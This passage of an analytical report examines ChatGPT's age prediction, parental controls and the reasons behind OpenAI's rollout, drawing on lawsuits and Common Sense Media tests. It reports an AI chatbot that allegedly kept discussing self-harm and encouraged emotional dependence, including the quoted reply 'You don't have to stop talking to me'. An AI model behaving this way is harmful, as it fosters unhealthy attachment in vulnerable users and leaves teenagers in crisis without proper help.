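| 11 | 226 | 46.9% | Under 13 |
| 12 | 1,315 | 62.9% | Under 13 |
| 13 | 1,485 | 76.4% | 13 or over |
| 14 | 1,596 | 89.7% | 13 or over |
| 16 | 923 | 98.7% | 13 or over |

The systems accepted most of the 12-year-olds and turned away almost a quarter of the 13-year-olds. The Age Check Certification Scheme therefore recommends a buffer around any age limit. A service for adults might accept people whose estimated age is at least 21, refuse those estimated to be under 15 and send everyone in between to a second check, such as an identity document. OpenAI's policy is similar in that it restricts accounts when the user's age is uncertain and offers a check through Persona, but minors benefit only if the model's prediction about them is uncertain.

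A wide buffer can make it rare for minors to pass. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers tests by NIST, the US government's standards institute. In its "Challenge 25" test, based on the practice of asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age, the software with the lowest error rate wrongly accepted about 1.7 per cent. However, many adults under 25 would have to show a document. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates the assurance from biometric age estimation as only low to medium, partly because it tends to be least accurate for teenagers and young adults. It says that in the worst cases, a system might take a 17-year-old for someone over 20 or for a child of 13.

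These results apply more to Persona's selfie check than to age prediction, which does not use faces. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025) covers systems that infer age from behaviour and records, which are closer to ChatGPT's age prediction. The evaluators reviewed nine providers' documents and interviewed vendors, but assessed accuracy "as claimed" and did not measure error rates. The trial therefore provides no benchmark for checking OpenAI's claim that it meets industry standards.

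The trial's examples show why some inferences are stronger than others. Someone whose name and address match an entry on Australia's electoral roll is probably an adult, because only adults can vote. Slang typical of younger children supports only a low-confidence guess about age. OpenAI's signals, such as hours of activity and topics of conversation, are more like slang than an electoral roll match.

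### The privacy objection

To find minors who say they are adults, OpenAI has to analyse adults' accounts too. People discuss their health, relationships and beliefs with ChatGPT, and the topics they raise now help determine how the company classifies them. The Age Check Certification Scheme warned that continuous monitoring of behaviour on services with user accounts may lead to profiling, and that companies may reuse an inference about age in other contexts.

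Users whose accounts offer the option can avoid the prediction by verifying their age, but they must give Persona a selfie or an identity document. Adults who want neither prediction nor verification have no equally simple alternative, though they can email objections to OpenAI. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* raises a wider concern that laws requiring age checks would encourage or even oblige companies to analyse biometric data.

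When OpenAI announced its plans, it called the system "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. OpenAI says Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of verification. OpenAI receives neither, only the user's birth date or an estimate of their age.

This reply addresses the privacy objection to selfies better than the objection to age prediction. Persona can delete a photograph after using it once, but age prediction requires OpenAI to keep analysing how people use their accounts. More information might make the model more accurate, but collecting it would strengthen the privacy objection.

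### The safeguards compared with the complaints

Age prediction directly addresses only one of the families' main accusations. It can help with others by moving minors into the teen experience, but only to the extent that the protections there work. Parental controls require a parent and a teenager to link their accounts.

| Alleged failure | Age prediction | Parental controls |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not identify or act on a minor's age | Addresses it directly, if the model recognises the minor | Do not address it |
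| ChatGPT kept talking about self-harm | Helps indirectly, through stricter content rules | Do not end the conversation |
| Nobody alerted the parents | Does not address it | Address it, if the accounts are linked and the system detects the danger |
| ChatGPT encouraged emotional dependence | Helps indirectly, through rules on how ChatGPT talks to teenagers | Help partly, by limiting hours and turning off memory |
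| OpenAI gave weak warnings about the risks | Barely helps, through notices and break reminders | Do not address it |

#### Unknown age

If Adam Raine or Amaurie Lacey gave his real birth date when he signed up, OpenAI could have applied teen protections to him without predicting his age. The company would have needed a way to discover his real age only if he claimed to be an adult. OpenAI's account records should show which birth date each boy gave.

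Adam's parents say ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. The Common Sense Media test suggests that account settings could still fail to reflect an age given in a chat in September 2026, since ChatGPT replied to a self-described 13-year-old while the account kept its adult settings. OpenAI could reduce this problem by switching users to the teen experience when they clearly say in a chat that they are a minor. Some users would be joking or writing fiction, but they could correct the mistake through Persona.

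#### Continued talk about self-harm

The Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide, but moving a teenager into the teen experience does not make it do so. Common Sense Media tested how ChatGPT responds instead, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds, so age prediction did not affect the results. Before testing, three psychiatrists decided that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers ran the prompts before and after the August launch.

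| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT named a hotline more often for prompts about suicide and self-harm than for other prompts, but the share of these responses that named one still fell from 88 to 77 per cent between the two rounds. The new teen settings did not necessarily cause the decline, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model in that time.

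Clinical reviewers judged much of ChatGPT's advice sound, and Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide or self-harm in its tests. This differs greatly from what the Raines allege about GPT-4o. But ChatGPT asked far fewer questions to check whether a user was in immediate danger, and still invited users in crisis to continue the chat.

#### No alert to parents

Age prediction can't alert a minor's parents because it doesn't identify them. To receive alerts, the families would have needed linked accounts, which OpenAI began offering after Adam and Amaurie died. A teenager can refuse to link accounts or undo the link at any time, and OpenAI does not check whether minors have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT.

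Linking accounts does not guarantee an alert. Common Sense Media's testers created more than a dozen new linked accounts and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but received no alerts. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI replied that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

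The testers received four alerts in separate tests that ran for weeks. Two came before the August launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on those subjects. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history. If so, a system like this might have alerted Adam's parents, because he wrote about suicide for months, but it could miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time.

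Parents also cannot read a linked teenager's chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. This protects the teenager's privacy, but parents who get no alert may know no more than the Raines did. Many parents will not use the controls. Common Sense Media said in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls, particularly on social media, fail most families because people do not understand or adopt them.

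#### Emotional dependence

OpenAI's rules for teenagers now explicitly cover the behaviour the families describe, but Common Sense Media found little change when it tested ChatGPT before and after the August launch with 168 prompts about friendship and other parts of growing up. ChatGPT consistently refused sexual and romantic role play. However, when a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

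The testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats, so a teenager who often starts a new chat may never get one. Parents with linked accounts can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, but the testers got around them by changing the device's time zone.

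#### Weak warnings

The Raines want prominent warnings about psychological dependency. New users of the teen experience see five introductory notices, one of which says that ChatGPT takes extra care with sensitive topics and may suggest a break. That notice describes a protection to teenagers but does not explain the danger of dependency. Parents who do not know that their child uses ChatGPT for emotional support would learn nothing from the notice.

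#### Adults

Three adults died in the first eight cases, and even perfect age prediction would have left them in the ordinary version of ChatGPT. Adults can now choose additional safety settings, but someone in a crisis may not look for them. To protect such users by default, OpenAI has to change how ChatGPT responds to everyone.

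## Why OpenAI introduced age prediction when it did

OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction on 16 September 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued and five days after the FTC sent out its orders. The timing suggests that the lawsuit and the inquiry could have led to the rollout, but OpenAI also wanted to loosen ChatGPT's rules for adults, and other companies were adding protections for teenagers. OpenAI's reasons for building the system may also have differed from its reasons for announcing it or switching it on when it did.

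### OpenAI's steps and the events around them

| Date | Outside event | OpenAI's step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies about children's safety | |
| 26 August | The Raines sue | Promises parental controls in a post about users in distress |
| 2 September | | Says parental controls will arrive within a month |
| 5 September | California's and Delaware's attorneys general write to OpenAI | |
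| 11 September | The FTC announces its orders | |
| 16 September | Parents testify in the Senate | Announces its plan for age prediction |
| 18 September | Senator Josh Hawley demands documents | |
| 29 September | | Launches parental controls |
| 2 October | Press reports that senators have asked about age verification | |
| 13 October | California's governor signs the companion-chatbot law | |
| 6 November | Plaintiffs file seven more suits | Publishes the Teen Safety Blueprint |
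| 9 December | Attorneys general send a second letter | |
| 18 December | | Publishes its under-18 principles and says it has begun rolling out age prediction |
| 1 January 2026 | Most of the California law takes effect | |
| 16 January | The attorneys general's deadline for commitments | |
| 20 January | | Announces the worldwide rollout |

OpenAI came closest to acknowledging outside influence on the day the Raines sued. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had meant to wait until after its next major update to write about users in distress, but was doing so sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during crises. It did not name Adam Raine or the lawsuit. It promised parental controls and stronger protections for teenagers, but did not mention age prediction.

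A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out plans for the next 120 days and described the work as having "already been underway". The company had started building features for families "earlier this year", possibly before the Raines sued. Even if so, it could have been reacting to Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, filed in October 2024.

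This plan did not include age prediction either. OpenAI may have decided on it in the next two weeks, or it may already have been working on it without saying so. If OpenAI made the decision in those two weeks, that would be strong evidence that outside pressure mattered.

### The Senate hearing

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on chatbots for the afternoon of 16 September. That morning, Altman (2025) explained in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* why OpenAI wanted to treat teenagers and adults differently. OpenAI (2025) described the planned system in *Building towards age prediction*. The company said it had spent the past two weeks expanding its conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers, but didn't name them.

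Hawley, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, remarked at the hearing that Altman's post had "just coincidentally" come out that morning. The remark is in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

Three parents testified: Matthew Raine, Megan Garcia and a Texas mother who had also sued Character.AI and spoke anonymously. Raine said OpenAI had asked for 120 days and that this was not enough. He wanted Altman to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. Garcia asked for age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, the group that later tested ChatGPT's teen protections, called for "robust age assurance" and a ban on AI companions for minors.

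OpenAI's plan fell short of all these demands, since it would estimate users' ages and let teenagers keep using a restricted ChatGPT. Raine also said he wouldn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to his son, which age prediction would not prevent.

In *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’*, O'Brien (2025) quoted Josh Golin, who runs the children's safety group Fairplay, as calling it "a fairly common tactic" to make a big announcement just before a damaging hearing. Golin is a critic and offered no inside knowledge of OpenAI's decision, but the company could have known the date of the hearing, and it chose when to publish its plan. When NPR covered the parents' testimony, OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters responded by citing age prediction and parental controls.

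The hearing better explains when OpenAI announced the system than why it decided to build it. OpenAI could write a post in a day or two, but building a working model would take much longer, and the company gave no launch date.

Some senators at the hearing believed lawsuits would force companies to change. Richard Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was preparing a bill to let people sue AI companies in federal court, and said, "if you put a price on this conduct, it'll change." At that point, the Raines' suit was three weeks old and no court had ruled on it. OpenAI faced bad publicity and might later have to pay damages.

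The senators kept pressing OpenAI afterwards. Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Escalates Probe Into AI Companies Over Youth Safety* (2025) reports that two senior Republicans asked OpenAI and three other companies about their age-verification tools. The Senate HELP Committee (2025), which handles health and education, asked OpenAI whether it had any such tools and requested an answer by 15 October. These questions came too late to prompt OpenAI's plan, but they would have made it embarrassing to abandon.

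### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI named neither the FTC nor a lawsuit in the posts in the table, but it mentioned both when reporters asked. On the day the Raines sued, a spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the company was reviewing the filing. After the FTC announced its orders, Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) included a statement in which OpenAI recognised that the agency had "open questions and concerns" and promised to respond directly. Neither statement connected the legal pressure with age prediction. A company being sued has good reason to avoid that connection, because plaintiffs could quote it as an admission that the earlier product was unsafe. OpenAI's silence is therefore weak evidence against the pressure explanation.

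OpenAI said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it had worked with policymakers "including the Attorneys General of California and Delaware". Both were then reviewing OpenAI's restructuring and had written to the company about the recent deaths. OpenAI's statement is direct evidence that state officials had some influence on parental controls. In the same post, OpenAI promised age prediction "over the coming months", but it didn't say what the two attorneys general had asked for or whether they had discussed age prediction.

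OpenAI also credited Common Sense Media, which it had consulted, and quoted Torney, who called the parental controls "a good starting point" less than two weeks after his testimony. But a year later, the group rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Teen Safety Blueprint* (2025), published on 6 November, "We aren't waiting for regulation to catch up." But it also presented the blueprint as a starting point for policymakers, so it was plainly thinking about future rules. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) described the company as trying to get ahead of criticism while states considered AI safety laws and senators introduced a bill to ban chatbots for minors. Showing that it could give teenagers a safer version of ChatGPT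 might help OpenAI argue against a ban.

*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 18 December, says the company was already "in the early stages" of rolling out age prediction on consumer plans. The system was therefore in use at least a month before the worldwide announcement. The attorneys general's deadline of 16 January can't explain why OpenAI started the rollout, though it might have affected when the company publicised it. Their letter of 9 December is also an unlikely cause, because OpenAI would have had at most nine days to build and release the system.

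OpenAI's own timetable could explain the December start. On 2 September it promised to launch as many of its planned safety improvements as possible before the end of the year. Age prediction was not among them, but the company may have added it to the same programme.

### The plan for adult content

Age prediction also had a commercial use. If OpenAI knew which users were minors, it could relax ChatGPT's rules for everyone else. Altman wrote in his September post that OpenAI had to separate users under 18 from the rest so that it could apply different rules to each group. He wrote that ChatGPT should flirt with an adult who asked for it and help an adult write a story depicting a suicide, but should do neither for a teenager.

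In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults. According to TechSpot, he stressed that this would not turn ChatGPT into a pornography generator. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said in December that she expected the "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026. When OpenAI announced the age prediction rollout in January, Reuters reported that it came as the company prepared to allow adult content. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* called age verification "a necessary first step" towards that plan.

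By March, doubts about the age checks were holding up adult mode. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes a delay to the risk of failed checks exposing millions of minors to explicit content. It also says advisers had warned of unhealthy emotional attachment and suicide.

On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved ChatGPT's "adult mode" indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) says the company had already delayed it twice. The newspaper, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, cited "growing pushback" over attachment to chatbots and the exposure of minors to sexual content.

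OpenAI gave other reasons. TechSpot reported that the company was refocusing on other products, which was also its explanation for closing its video app, Sora. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do.

According to the Brazilian newspaper column *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026), the plan still had no launch date on 6 September 2026, and ChatGPT was still restricting erotic requests. Press coverage up to early December reports no launch.

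OpenAI kept age prediction after shelving adult mode. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that the company then launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. So erotica cannot be the only reason OpenAI wants to know who is a minor. It could still have been an important reason in 2025, because a company can build a system for one purpose and keep it for another.

### Foreign rules, competitors and advertising

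OpenAI might also have wanted to prepare for laws outside the United States. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the Senate hearing that other countries already had safeguards to give young people a different experience from adults. In *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, OpenAI later asked European policymakers for rules that protect young people while supporting innovation.

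European rules are unlikely to have been the main reason OpenAI introduced age prediction, since it launched the system in the European Union last. The rules seem to have delayed the launch there, as OpenAI said it needed the extra weeks "to account for regional requirements". Still, the prospect of age-check laws in many countries could have made a worldwide system more attractive.

Competitors are a more plausible influence. YouTube already estimated users' ages, and Biometric Update compared ChatGPT's system to YouTube's. By September 2025, Character.AI and Meta had also announced new protections for teenagers. J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, noted that OpenAI had published three posts on the subject in two weeks. She thought AI companies could no longer do without such protections, but she runs a consultancy that advises companies on youth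 safety, so she has an interest in their agreeing.

Legal pressure could still have been a cause even if OpenAI was following an industry trend, because some of the other companies were under the same pressure. On the day of the Senate hearing, Character.AI, which Garcia had already sued, faced a new suit over the death of a 13-year-old, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. YouTube is a better example of a separate influence, since its system was not made for a companion chatbot. It showed OpenAI that a large service could estimate ages from behaviour without asking every user for a document.

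Advertising may have influenced the launch. Reuters noted that OpenAI had announced ads for some US users the week before. OpenAI does not show ads in the teen experience, so it needs a way to tell which accounts to exclude. However, the plan for age prediction predated the ad announcement by four months, and Reuters did not suggest that one led to the other.

### Weighing the explanations

| Explanation | Timing | OpenAI's statements | Fit with the design |
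|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits, the FTC study and other official pressure | Fits the September announcement well, but the December start less closely | Never given as a reason for age prediction | Fits the limits on self-harm content and the cautious default |
| More freedom for adults, including erotica | Part of the plan from the first day | Given openly as a reason | Fits the route back to full access and the limits on sexual role play |
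| Rules outside the US | Fits poorly, because the EU came last | Mentioned as a reason for delay in the EU | Fits a separate experience for minors, but explains little else |
| Competitors' systems | YouTube's came first | Not mentioned | Fits the use of behaviour to estimate age |

The design of age prediction gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI introduced it mainly to allow erotica. Altman promised erotica only to verified adults, so OpenAI could have required proof of age only from people who wanted it. Instead, the company estimates the age of users who have never asked for sexual content, and it also restricts material about violence, dieting and self-harm. These choices make more sense if OpenAI also wanted to protect teenagers, or to show critics that it was doing so.

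Along with legal pressure, OpenAI's wish to loosen the rules for adults helps explain why it chose age prediction. The company could have responded to the families by making ChatGPT more cautious with everyone, or by requiring proof of age from every user. Age prediction let it restrict teenagers while leaving most adults undisturbed, and Altman had said he wanted to extend adults' freedom.

Lawsuits and official scrutiny probably made OpenAI announce protections for teenagers sooner and give them higher priority, and its plans for adults probably made age prediction more appealing than the alternatives. Altman's own statements support the explanation about adults, but the evidence that outside pressure influenced OpenAI is circumstantial, except for the company's remark about the "heartbreaking cases".

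The effect of the FTC study is harder to separate from that of the lawsuits. Meador had cited the Raines' case in his statement on the study, and California's and Delaware's attorneys general had also raised the recent deaths with OpenAI. The Raines' lawsuit may have influenced OpenAI partly by drawing the attention of officials who could put pressure on the company themselves. The FTC probably contributed little to the September plan, because OpenAI had promised stronger protections for teenagers two weeks before the FTC's orders, and the plan came only five days after them.

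### Why the order of events is not enough

Outside events were so frequent that OpenAI's steps could easily have followed them closely by chance. The table lists twelve such events, and about half the days from 26 August to 20 January were either the date of one or within the week after it. Five of OpenAI's seven steps came on those days. If the company had picked its dates at random, there would have been about a 23 per cent chance of five or more doing so.

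Three of OpenAI's steps each came on the same day as an outside event. If the dates were random, that many matches would occur only about 1 per cent of the time, which suggests that OpenAI timed some announcements to respond to public criticism. But the match on 6 November, when OpenAI published its Teen Safety Blueprint and lawyers filed seven suits, is probably a coincidence. OpenAI had shared the blueprint with Axios before publishing it, and nothing suggests the company knew that lawyers would file the suits that day.

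Even if OpenAI timed the announcement deliberately, that would not show why it built the system. Establishing that the pressure caused the rollout would require showing that OpenAI would otherwise have dropped age prediction, delayed it or designed it differently.

### Documents that could settle the question

The most valuable record would be the first approved plan for age prediction, with its date. If OpenAI had approved and staffed the project before 26 August 2025, the Raines' suit could not have prompted it. Comparing the planned launch date with the actual one would then show whether OpenAI had sped up the work. If the project began in early September, messages between the managers who approved it could show whether they were discussing the lawsuit, the attorneys general or the FTC.

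If OpenAI's plans for adult mode listed age prediction as a launch requirement, and managers set the system's deadline to match adult mode's launch, that would support the commercial explanation and Reuters' account of the rollout. Records of how the company chose the score at which it treats a user as a minor could show how it weighed failing to identify teenagers against annoying adults. Drafts of the 16 September posts, and emails about when to publish them, could show whether OpenAI chose the date because of the hearing.

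The FTC has asked for some material of this kind through its questions about age checks. In *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley's office announced a demand for all of OpenAI's communications about its chatbot policies. In a parallel letter to Meta, Hawley (2025) asked for safety tests and risk assessments by 17 October, but offered to discuss keeping confidential material private.

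The families can also ask for the records in discovery. Lawyers' advice about the suits would probably stay privileged, and it may include the frankest discussion of whether to change ChatGPT because of them. Ordinary planning documents and messages between engineers usually would not be privileged.
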